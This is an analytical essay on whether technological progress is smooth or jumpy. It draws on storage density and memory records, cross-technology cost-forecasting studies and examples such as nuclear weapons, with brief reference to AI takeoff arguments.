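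The famous 2009 projection, in Kryder and Kim's *After Hard Drives* (2009), assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, density would have risen from 530 Gb/in² in 2009 to about 21,500 in 2020, but the actual record was 1,300. The projected price of $40 for 40 TB is $1 per terabyte, whereas the average terabyte of disk storage sold in 2020 cost $18.80. Zyga's press account, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as 14 TB rather than 40, which was also far out of reach. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) dismissed the projection because laptop disks held about 500 GB each and would have needed to hold 20 TB.

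Kryder and Kim's assumed growth rate of 40% a year was slightly cautious, since density had grown by an average of about 44% a year since 1956 and much faster around 2000. Despite half a century of supporting data, the density they projected was wrong by a factor of sixteen within eleven years. Their purpose was to compare disks with possible replacements, and they correctly concluded that disks would still be cheaper per terabyte in 2020, when flash memory cost an average of $129 per terabyte.

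Knowledge of the physics would have helped forecasters more than a longer data series. When products were at around 300 Gb/in², the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* warned that perpendicular recording would soon reach its limit near 1,000 Gb/in². The technology did run into trouble at about that density, but the assumption that a successor would be ready in time proved wrong.

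The mistaken expectation that disk prices would keep falling at the old rate mattered to libraries and archives. Many people had assumed that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, because later costs would be negligible. Rosenthal (2016), an engineer who writes about long-term storage, calculates that by 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

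Industry roadmaps still assume faster growth than products have achieved. In their 2025 comparison, Lauhoff and Shahidi found that the disk roadmap assumed growth of 15% a year, against 8% for actual products since 2012. For flash memory, the roadmap figure was 43% and the actual figure was 33%.

### DRAM

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory that holds whatever a computer is using. It stores each bit as electric charge. According to a textbook passage that Rieber quotes, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of their DRAM chips every three years for about twenty years. That is growth of 59% a year, or about ten-thousandfold over the two decades.

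A buyer would have seen the capacity of the largest chip stay the same for three years and then quadruple. None of these increases was a discontinuity, because each brought exactly three years of progress after a three-year wait.

From 1998, capacity doubled only every two years, or 41% a year. It then took four years to double, from 2006 to 2010, which is 19% a year. At 19% a year, capacity would grow 32-fold in twenty years instead of ten-thousandfold. The textbook attributes the slowdown to manufacturing difficulties. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well, although the number of transistors on processors was still growing quickly.

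These figures are for bits per chip, so they don't exactly measure the change in bits per area. If chips grew larger over the period, density rose more slowly than capacity.

### Flash memory and the move to stacking

Phones and solid-state drives depend on flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. Manufacturers originally made it denser by shrinking its memory cells. Zyga reported in 2009 that flash would hit technical limits to further scaling before 2020. During the 2010s, manufacturers turned to stacking cells in layers and storing several bits in each cell.

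Stacking could easily have produced a discontinuity. Density is the number of bits per unit of chip area, counted across all layers, so 24 layers of unchanged cells would hold 24 times as much as one. Flash density grew by about 29% a year from 2008 to 2012, so a 24-fold gain within a year would have been almost twelve years ahead of trend.

Nothing like this appears in the IBM figures:

| Year | Flash (Gb/in²) | Disk (Gb/in²) |
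|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 200 | 380 |
| 2010 | 330 | 635 |
| 2012 | 550 | 750 |
| 2013 | 850 | 900 |
| 2014 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 2020 | 4,700 | 1,300 |
| 2023 | 9,806 | 1,400 |
| 2025 | about 18,600 | about 2,130 |

From 2012 to 2025, flash density grew by 31% a year, almost the same rate as before. The largest single step came in 2024, when density rose from 9,806 to about 18,000. This step was only about 16 months ahead of trend, and it followed a year in which density barely rose.

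Stacking memory cells did not produce a big jump in storage density, probably because stacked cells don't have to be small. If each cell takes up twelve times as much area, a 24-layer chip holds only twice as much as a single-layer chip of the same size. Manufacturers could therefore begin with large cells, which were easier to make, and add layers over the following years.

Flash overtook disks in storage density in 2014. In a combined record of the densest storage on sale, density grew about 12% a year before the change and about 30% a year after it, and the jump at the change was equal to only a year and a half of progress. But a terabyte of flash still cost about eight times as much as a terabyte of disk that year.

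### Prices in the shortage

Recent prices have moved almost independently of density. The prices below are the industry's total revenue divided by the total storage it shipped, so they also change when customers switch to cheaper or more expensive products.

| Year | Flash density (Gb/in²) | Flash price per TB | Disk density (Gb/in²) | Disk price per TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9,414 | $95 | 1,300 | $15.50 |
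| 2023 | 9,806 | $50 | 1,400 | $15.80 |
| 2024 | about 18,000 | $75 | about 1,800 | $16 |
| 2025 | about 18,600 | $66–70 | about 2,130 | $15 |

In 2023 the price of flash almost halved while density rose by only 4%. The next year density nearly doubled and the price rose by half. Disk density increased by about 50% between 2023 and 2025, and the price hardly changed.

The 2024 rise in flash prices was partly a recovery from a slump, and the yearly average for 2025 shows little sign of a shortage. The pressure on prices is clearer in 2026. Rosenthal wrote in June that demand from AI was driving up the cost of flash and that disk prices were "skyrocketing". He said the figures Lauhoff and Shahidi presented at the March meeting were too early to show the full effect. At the same meeting, Seagate announced that it had begun shipping 40 TB drives, and All About Industries describes a 44 TB design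 from Western Digital.

A record density cannot fall by definition, and during a shortage manufacturers still know how to make the denser product, even if they cannot make enough of it. But prices can rise whenever customers want more than the factories can supply. The rise from $50 to $75 undid about two years of the usual decline in flash prices, and someone who tracked only price might have mistaken it for a technological setback.

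### Whether money kept the pace steady

Disk and flash manufacturers sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of products a year and spent steadily, and their technologies made very few sudden leaps. The rate of improvement still varied. Nagy and colleagues found that progress in information storage had sped up over the long run, but growth in disk density slowed after 2010.

One explanation is that investment in disks was not sustained. TRENDFOCUS, a market research firm, says disk makers cut their development budgets and staff and moved the remaining money to fewer, less risky projects. Annual disk sales fell from about $33 billion in 2014 to $13 billion in 2023, as flash replaced disks in laptops and other devices.

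The cuts may have prolonged the slowdown, but they probably didn't start it. Sales stayed between $33 billion and $38 billion every year from 2008 to 2014, yet density growth fell from about 29% a year in 2008–10 to 9% in 2010–14. It then fell to about 5% a year from 2014 to 2022, while sales were shrinking.

Rieber blames the slower decline in disk prices on the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed some disk factories. Rosenthal replies that the slowdown had begun in 2010. The density figures support him, because damaged factories can make disks scarce for a year or two but cannot explain more than a decade of slow progress in density. The limits of perpendicular recording and the long delay to HAMR are a better explanation.

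Flash is the exception, with density growing at a nearly constant 30% a year since 2008. Annual flash sales rose from $10 billion in 2008 to $60 billion in 2022. Sales are only a rough guide to research spending, but if the two grew together, flash makers needed increasing effort to maintain that growth rate, much as chipmakers did with transistors.

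## Tests on dozens of technologies at once

People usually study a technology closely because something interesting happened to it, so to learn how often progress is smooth in general, we need samples chosen without regard to jumps. Farmer and Lafond applied one simple forecasting rule to 53 technologies and measured its errors. Costs mostly stayed within the range the rule allows, although that range is wide. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) found nearly the opposite in electronic components, where the best specifications on sale improved mainly in sudden steps. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what each study measured and how often.

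### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre. They included any technology with usable data. Chemicals were the largest group, and the others included transistors, solar panels and beer. They then dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

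Their model has one line:

*log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise*

Drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and volatility is the typical size of the noise. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. (The drifts below are all for falling costs, so they appear without the minus sign.)

A forecaster using this model starts from the latest cost and extends it at the average past rate. The more traditional method is to fit a line through all the past costs and assume that future costs will stay close to it. The two methods differ most after a surprise, such as an unexpected drop in cost. The fitted line implies that the cost will soon return to the old path. The random walk moves the whole future path down and keeps its slope, which is also the right response to a one-off jump. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives more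 accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The model also predicts how large its own errors should be:

*typical error = volatility × √(years ahead + years ahead² ÷ number of past yearly changes)*

The first term inside the brackets grows because each year adds new surprises. The second grows because the forecaster must estimate the drift, and the effect of any error in that estimate builds up over time. With an estimate based on five past changes, the typical forecast error is 1.1 times the volatility after one year, 5.5 times after ten years and 10 times after twenty. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year error is less than six times the volatility.

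### What the hindcasts found

A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at an earlier date, then checked against what happened. Farmer and Lafond made every hindcast they could, using six years of costs each time to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with time at about the predicted rate, but they were too large throughout. The average squared error was about twice what it should have been if each year's noise were independent of the last. Assuming that 63% of each year's surprise carries over into the next year's change gave a good match. For example, if a cost falls by 10 percentage points more than expected one year, it tends to fall by about 6 points more than expected the next.

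Good and bad years therefore seem to come in runs, but some of this may be an artefact. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging can link neighbouring years in this way. Averaging a pure random walk over each year produces a carry-over of about 27%. Their estimates of the carry-over from the individual series also averaged about a quarter. They could not establish why they needed a much higher figure to match the forecast errors.

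The forecasts improved as the researchers used more history, up to the 16 past changes they tested in detail. We would expect this if each technology keeps roughly the same pace for decades, since older data would have been misleading if the pace often changed. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic on average, though few of the series were long enough to test them.

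Several of the series contain structural breaks, where the trend changed. The model does not account for breaks, but the hindcasts covered periods in which they occurred, so the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

They also found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme surprises that occur far more often than a normal distribution would predict. Heavy tails are what we would expect to see if discontinuities were common. But the check was fairly weak. When the researchers simulated technologies with heavy-tailed noise, the noise mostly increased the errors of short-range forecasts, whereas the real errors were also too large at long range. So heavy tails cannot be the main reason for the excess, but a few extreme surprises could still be present. Even after the researchers allowed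 for carry-over, the real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted. The gap at one year was close to the limit of what chance would explain, and heavy tails would affect short-range forecasts the most.

These forecasts are also less precise than they may seem. In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. The model's central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents. With carry-over included, the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price will not fall by 2030 at roughly 5%. The model is therefore consistent with a price of 2 cents in 2030, which would be about 20 years ahead of trend, and with a price no lower than in 2013.

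### When noise looks like a jump

Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

*volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × drift*

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

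The paper does not calculate how surprising a discontinuity would be under the model, but the arithmetic is simple. For a technology to make ten extra years of progress in a single year, its log cost has to fall by ten times the drift more than expected. Dividing that by the volatility gives the size of the surprise in standard deviations. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list the drifts and volatilities to three decimal places:

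| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Ten-year jump, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.240 | 21 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.383 | 12 |
| Milk (a performance measure, not a cost) | 0.020 | 0.023 | 9 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.153 | 8 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.031 | 0.089 | 3.5 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.080 | 2.8 |

A ten-year jump in DRAM would require the cost to fall by more than 99% in a year. That is a change of 12 standard deviations, which normally distributed noise would essentially never produce, so such a jump would be strong evidence that something unusual had happened. A ten-year jump in aluminium requires the price to fall by only about a fifth, which is 2.5 standard deviations using Farmer and Lafond's rounded figures of 0.02 and 0.08. The chance of such a jump is between 0.3% and 0.6% a year, depending on the rounding, or between 11% and 22%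 over the 39 yearly changes in the aluminium series.

The true risk of a false alarm is higher, because a forecaster has to estimate the drift from the same noisy data. With only five past changes, the estimate for aluminium has a typical error of 0.036, which is larger than the drift. If a run of bad years makes the past rate look like 0.5% a year, an ordinary fall of 8% would count as 16 years of progress, or a 15-year discontinuity after subtracting the year that passed.

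Slow, noisy trends therefore produce "ten-year jumps" by chance, while fast trends hardly ever do. Milk improved as slowly as aluminium but so steadily that a ten-year jump would have been remarkable. AI Impacts tried to exclude chance jumps with its "robust" label, but its wider count of moderate discontinuities probably includes some.

### DNA sequencing

The cost of sequencing DNA fell abruptly after 2007, which makes it a good test of a model of steady progress. Farmer and Lafond used 13 yearly figures, starting in 2001, for the cost of a human-sized genome. The cost fell about 57% a year (a drift of 0.84), the fastest in the sample, with a volatility of 0.83. The fitted line predicts a volatility of about 0.66 for a technology improving that fast, so sequencing was only about a quarter more erratic than predicted.

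This is weaker support for the model than it appears, because a short series can hide a very abrupt change. A sudden fall increases both the average and the volatility that we use to judge whether the fall was unusual. Among 12 yearly changes, no single change can be more than 3.2 standard deviations from their average, however extreme it is. The largest fall that could have happened in one year of this series is about 32-fold, and even that would be only about three years ahead of the average rate. It would be further ahead of the slower trend before 2007, which a forecaster at the time would have used.

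Sequencing also had almost no influence on the overall result. Its 13-year series allows only 28 hindcasts, or 0.4% of the total. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplied 1,270, about a fifth. Six long series (milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, DRAM and solar panels) supplied more than half. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. They also repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in the same way. These checks show that the average result is solid, but the forecasts for one technology could still be badly wrong without much effect on an average over thousands of forecasts.

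A sudden fall also distorts later forecasts. In the hindcasts, the estimated drift depended only on the first and last of six yearly costs. If a cost fell tenfold in one year, the forecaster would spread that fall over the five changes and expect a similar share of it every future year. A ten-year forecast would then be too low by a factor of 100. A longer history reduces this error because the one-off fall is averaged over more years.

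### Time or experience

The rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year is a general version of Moore's law. Many analysts prefer Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane production. Under this law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate that each doubling cut the cost by 23%.

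The researchers tested both laws on 51 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it and electric ranges because production was not growing. The Moore's law forecasts used only past costs. The Wright's law forecasts also used the industry's actual future production, which nobody would know in practice. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast overestimated progress, the other's usually did too.

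The reason is that production of most of these goods grew exponentially. Cumulative production then grows exponentially too, and much more smoothly, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. For aluminium, the volatility of yearly growth was 0.256 for production and 0.040 for cumulative production. If cumulative production grows steadily, doubling every three years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% every year. Nobody looking at the costs could tell whether time or the growth in production made them fall.

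The two laws give different forecasts if production suddenly surges or stops. One such surge came during the Second World War. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a later study by Lafond and others, which found that production experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products. Lafond and colleagues stress that for most peacetime technologies, the link between production and cost is well established but its cause is not. Building more units may make them cheaper, and lower prices may also lead people to buy more.

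Both laws allow for smooth progress, and because they performed similarly, we cannot tell from the 51 technologies whether that progress would have continued without growing production. A forecaster who extends a cost trend therefore also assumes that production will keep growing, even if production does not appear in the formula.

### Improvement rates across 1,757 fields

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate how fast nearly every technology improves. They sorted about 5 million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 fields by what the inventions do and what knowledge they use. The estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for one kind of computer network software. Most of the fastest fields are in software.

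The researchers estimated these rates from patent citations, because good performance data exists for only about 30 fields, which cover less than 15% of patents. In those fields, technologies tend to improve faster when their patents are more central in the citation network, meaning that many chains of citations between earlier and later inventions pass through them. The researchers fitted a formula for this relationship to the measured fields and applied it to all the others. In earlier work, a similar measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so an estimate for a single field could be well off. The spread between the slowest and fastest fields is probably more reliable than their exact order.

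Because rates of improvement differ so widely, measuring jumps in years of progress makes large jumps much easier to find in slow fields. A product that performs 25% better than its predecessor represents nearly 12 years of progress in the slowest field, but only a month or two in the fastest.

The study cannot show how smooth progress was in each field, because its formula gives a single average rate and assumes that performance grows exponentially. The researchers support that assumption by citing Farmer and Lafond, among others.

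### The evidence for steps

M'Hamdi and Jeong describe a 2005 study in which Sood and Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets. Performance rose in steps, with little improvement between them. Many business writers had expected an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off.

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for the same pattern in 1.74 million product records from DigiKey and Mouser, two distributors of electronic components. They selected 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and built a record trend from those values. They defined a substantial advance as a rise of more than about 26% from one observation to the next, and grouped advances in consecutive years into episodes.

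Of the 63 episodes they found, 49 (77.8%) lasted only one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, an average of 79.3% of the improvement came in the first year, compared with a third if the pace had been even. The share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold from about 12% to 100%.

These figures seem to contradict smooth progress, but the method favours steps. A record trend cannot fall, so a weak year leaves it flat and the next strong year has to make up the difference. In an invented example, the underlying technology improves by exactly 10% a year, but the best product in the catalogue varies from year to year:

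| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying technology | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Best product that year | 100 | 95 | 130 | 125 | 120 | 165 |
| Record so far | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 165 |

The record has two substantial advances, of 30% and 27%. Each took a single year, and the first accounts for all of the improvement in its three-year window. A researcher using this method would conclude that progress came entirely in steps, even though the technology improved at a constant pace.

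Single-year episodes would also be common if advances happened at random. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found substantial advances in 11% of the yearly observations. If every year had an 11% chance of an advance, regardless of the year before, 89% of episodes would last only one year, which is more than the 77.8% they found in their smaller set. The 79.3% figure has a similar problem, because every window starts in a year the researchers chose for its large gain.

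M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their method creates steps, and say that a comparison with a model of smooth progress is still needed. They also warn that some years are missing from the data, so an improvement that appears to have taken one year may have taken longer. Their graphs still show real differences between capabilities. For example, memory clock speed rose fairly gradually, while the maximum output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly changed.

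They also tried to predict which years would bring an advance. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a year with an advance above a year without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple model based on past records scored 0.54 in 2009 and 0.62 in 2016. Adding 20 further indicators, such as the number of competing manufacturers, lowered the score by 0.04 on average across 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. A forecaster might therefore predict a component's average rate of improvement reasonably well but have little idea which year will bring the next big gain.

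### How one technology can look both smooth and stepped

The two studies use very different measures. An advance of 26% is about half a year of progress for a technology improving as fast as DRAM, but more than ten years for one improving as slowly as aluminium. Most of the steps in fast-improving electronics would therefore fall far short of a moderate discontinuity. Farmer and Lafond tested whether costs strayed further from the forecast than ordinary noise would explain, rather than looking for steps. A 26% change in one year is well within the normal range for DRAM.

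The length of time between observations matters just as much. Over longer periods, a steady drift builds up faster than noise, because good and bad surprises partly cancel out. On Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of solar panels has about a one in four chance of rising in any given year, but less than a 2% chance of being higher after 20 years, even if surprises carry over from one year to the next. The price would therefore look erratic in yearly data but almost certain to fall in data taken every 20 years. Likewise, the three-yearly steps in DRAM capacity would not show up in data taken every three years.

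Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a price halves overnight on 1 July, from $100 to $50. The yearly average drops from $100 to $75 that year and $50 the next, so it falls by 25% and then 33%, although the price fell only once. Many of Farmer and Lafond's costs are yearly averages, so any sudden fall would look more gradual in their data.

Singh and colleagues also distinguish a single product generation from a whole field. One generation may improve quickly and then level off, but another often takes over before the field slows down. They cite 1995 research on the equipment that prints circuits onto chips, in which an apparent limit on performance turned out to be temporary. The steps that Sood and Tellis found could be such generations, and a series of these steps can look like a smooth exponential over several decades.

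Cost and performance can also improve at different rates, as they did with the fast but expensive computers of the 1940s. A leap by a few record-setting products might hardly change the average cost, which covers all the products that people buy. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that, for the median capability, only 1.46% of products reached at least three-quarters of the record level.

The two sets of results are compatible because average costs can follow a noisy but persistent trend for decades while the best product on sale improves in steps a year or more apart. The steps matter to a company that needs a particular specification by next spring. They matter much less when planning for 2045, though such plans need to allow for the very wide range of outcomes that accumulates over 20 years.

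### What these samples could have missed

More than half of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series have at most 15 years of data. All 53 together contain 949 yearly changes, which is plenty for studying ordinary noise but not for detecting rare events. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, we would expect about one in the dataset, with a 39% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that large jumps are rarer than AI Impacts estimated.

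Farmer and Lafond's selection method also gave their sample a mild bias against jumps, unlike AI Impacts' list, which is biased towards them. They kept a technology only if its average improvement was large compared with its volatility. Consider a product whose cost stays flat for 20 years apart from one sudden fall. The fall raises both the average improvement and the volatility, so the product misses the required level of significance however large the fall is. Farmer and Lafond would therefore have dropped a technology that made all its progress in a single jump.

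Survivorship bias is another problem. The database consists of examples from published research on falling costs, and researchers had more reason to write about products that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues warn that it probably has a strong sample bias. The data also misses improvements in quality, so a television that costs the same as last year's but has a much better picture would register as no progress.

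Perhaps the most important gap is that a cost series begins only when a product goes on sale, so it cannot include the improvement over whatever people used before. For example, a database of this kind would list the first transatlantic telegraph cable as a new technology and start with its first price. Farmer and Lafond's results are good evidence about how existing products get cheaper, but they are much less useful to a forecaster who expects an entirely new method to replace an old one.

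## Why sustained investment might smooth progress, and where it has not

Flash memory density and calculations per dollar both rose for decades without a large jump, and companies spent heavily on both. That spending may partly explain why progress was so smooth. The case for this is fairly strong when a product has many parts and its buyers pay for overall performance, but much weaker when one new material or energy source can set the record alone, as happened with superconductors and nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

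### The argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, considers a metric that many people are working hard to improve. It predicts that the work will split into many smaller problems, with different people on each. Some of these problems depend on one another, so solving one early brings little benefit until the others are solved. Others offer alternative routes to the same improvement, so fast progress on one partly offsets slow progress on another. Researchers also look for the easy gains first, so a single idea that produces a large jump becomes increasingly hard to find.

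*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) relies on a different premise, that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build the worse version earlier, and the better version will be only a small step beyond it. Christiano, an AI researcher, was writing about AI, but he thinks the premise has an excellent record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his essay revisits older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and adds new ones.

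Investment matters to Christiano's premise because somebody has to pay for the worse versions that come before a good one. A company with customers for this year's product can sell a mediocre version and improve it next year. An inventor who has no customers until the device is nearly perfect may have to work in private for a decade, and that decade's progress then appears in the public record all at once.

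### Adding up many small parts

Suppose a product has 100 parts that contribute equally to its performance, and each part normally adds one unit of improvement a year. One year, a single part makes ten years' progress while the other 99 add one unit each. The product improves by 109 units instead of 100, which puts it about a month ahead of trend.

Having many parts also reduces ordinary noise. If the parts have good and bad years independently, the volatility of a product with 100 parts is only a tenth of the volatility of a single part. In practice, the parts often share suppliers, budgets and scientific knowledge, so their good years tend to coincide. If *r* is the correlation between any two parts and *n* is the number of parts,

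*volatility of the whole = volatility of one part × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

With 100 parts and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the whole is about 46% as volatile as one part, and even with a million parts that would fall only to 45%. The DeepMind researchers expect progress on alternative routes to be at least partly uncorrelated, which is reasonable, but even a modest correlation removes much of the smoothing.

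A big enough leap in one part also shows up in the average. If one of the 100 parts made 7,000 years of progress in a year, the whole product would finish that year 70 years ahead of trend.

Another assumption in the example is that the metric is a sum of its parts. Many metrics combine their parts in other ways, which greatly changes the effect of improving one part. The table shows what happens when one of 100 equal parts, or one of 100 equally good competing designs, improves tenfold.

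| What the metric depends on | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|
| The sum of all the parts | Rises by 9% |
| The weakest part | None |
| The best of the competing designs | Rises tenfold |

The record temperature for superconductors depends only on the best material, so even if a thousand laboratories studied a thousand materials, one discovery could still make the record jump. More laboratories would make progress smoother if there are materials that fall between the old record and the new one, because those would be more likely to be found first.

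Record trends track only the best performer, so this problem is common. Grace would intuitively expect the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, and that to be jumpier than the top speed of transport in general. Adding competitors to a category makes its record less dependent on any one firm's release schedule. But Grace also points out that even a broad record can bend sharply when a new method overtakes the old one.

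### Waiting for the slowest part

A similar calculation applies to work that researchers have to do in sequence. Suppose a team needs 100 days to design, build and test each new version of a product, and 20 of those days go on one test. A new machine then makes the test instantaneous. Each version now takes 80 days, so the team finishes 25% more versions a year. In general,

*speed of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up of the step)*

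where *share* is the fraction of the original time that the step took. Merely doubling the speed of the test would make the team 11% faster, so an infinite improvement in this step is worth only a little more than twice as much as a twofold one.

The benefit was limited because the test was a small part of the work. If it had taken 90 of the 100 days, eliminating it would have made the team ten times as fast. Bottlenecks therefore protect against jumps only if no single step takes up most of the time.

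Progress can also jump when one part of a technology holds back the whole. The other parts may keep improving, but their gains only show once the last part is fixed. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was far faster than earlier crossings because aeroplanes were already fast by the time they had enough range. People who cared only about crossing oceans would have had little reason to make aeroplanes faster before then, but plenty of others wanted fast aeroplanes for shorter trips. A part that is useful in several products can improve far beyond what any one of them can use.

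*Which technologies get better faster?* (Chandler, 2011) describes a mathematical model, built by James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, that represents a technology as a set of components and the connections between them. They used it to study how those connections affect the rate of progress, and found that more complex designs improve more slowly.

Progress might be slower when a technology's components depend on one another. Suppose an engineer's change to any one component has an even chance of working. If the component stands alone, half of all changes succeed. If every change also requires changes to three other components, and all four have to work, only one attempt in sixteen succeeds, so the same number of engineers makes much slower progress.

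McNerney and colleagues also found that some patterns of connection create bottlenecks that make improvement stop and start. This is a problem for the smoothing argument, because dependence between parts can slow progress without making it steadier. At the time, the researchers had only begun to compare the model with large data sets. One of them, Jessika Trancik of MIT, thought the model was most useful for comparing two technologies with similar components but designs of different complexity.

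The AI Impacts survey gives mixed evidence on whether technologies with more parts improve more smoothly. Grace found it intuitive that the energy density of fuel would be jumpier than the power of engines, and engine power jumpier than the speed of cars, since each depends on more parts than the one before. But the survey's eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy.

### Easy gains and poor first versions

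We expect each further gain within an established approach to take more work, and the chip industry's 18-fold increase in researchers fits this. That makes a jump less likely while an industry keeps refining one method. But nobody has yet collected the easy gains of a new approach, so we expect faster progress when an industry switches to one.

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) draws on his work on the AI Impacts survey to observe that the first version of a major new technology is almost always poor, and that it then improves quickly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication.

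Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors give up everything they can spare to reach a milestone. A team trying to fly a wartime bomber across an ocean will optimise it for range and leave out the bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his competitors pursued more practical designs that were much harder to get right. These early compromises leave many improvements for other engineers to find.

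He gives several examples of how much faster progress became:

| Metric | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | about 300 years, under sail | about 50 years with steam, then under 20 with aircraft |
| Telecommunications (capacity × distance) | 6 years | 2 years, with fibre optics |
| Intensity of artificial light | about 10 years, from 1800 to 1945 | 6 months, for over 15 years after the first laser in 1960 |

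Light intensity that doubles every six months grows about a billionfold in 15 years, compared with less than threefold at the old rate. A forecaster who dismissed the first laser because it was weak would have been badly wrong within a few years.

These poor first versions only partly support Christiano's premise. The first transatlantic cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight are both on Korzekwa's list of unimpressive beginnings, but they are also among the ten largest jumps in the AI Impacts survey. An inventor who sacrifices everything else for one attribute can produce a large jump in that attribute with almost no practical value. It is therefore safer to predict that overall usefulness will improve smoothly than that any single measurement will.

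Korzekwa also found that less famous advances usually came shortly before the famous ones. Doctors already had an effective treatment for syphilis when penicillin arrived, and physicists had produced very bright flashes of light before the laser. This earlier progress often reduced or eliminated the jump he had expected to find.

His remaining pattern is that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody succeeded. The team behind the first Atlantic cable argued over how signals travel through very long wires, and the cable failed as a result. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. So even if a technology improves in small steps, the people working on it may not know which approach is about to improve.

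He thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. He had not checked them statistically, and most of his examples came from a list of suspected discontinuities, which we would expect to contain unusual cases. He also named computer hardware as an obvious exception to the faster pace.

### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of that explosive. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that by 1940, more than a thousand years later, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500.

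AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Relative effectiveness had doubled a little less than twice in about eleven centuries, or once every 600 years. Going from just under 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at that pace. With a linear trend, or without the early gunpowder, the jump is still more than 3,000 years. These figures slightly understate the jump, because they use the weight of the entire nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of conventional bombs.

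Nuclear weapons lacked several conditions that the smoothing argument depends on. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, so nobody had spent decades investing in fission weapons and making the easy improvements. The explosives industry had been working on chemical explosives, whose energy per kilogram rose by just 20% in the century before 1945, according to Korzekwa. Grace adds that nuclear weapons seem to have already been well worth a huge effort by the time people understood they were possible. If people had understood this earlier, when a bomb was barely affordable, they might have approached it more gradually.

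The Manhattan Project's sudden surge of money mainly affected when the discontinuity in explosives happened, because nuclear physics determined its size. About 90% of the project's budget went on building factories and producing fissile material. With a tenth of the money, the United States would presumably have taken much longer to produce enough material for a bomb, but the bomb would still have been thousands of times as effective as TNT. Even a fifty-year delay would have reduced the discontinuity by less than 1%.

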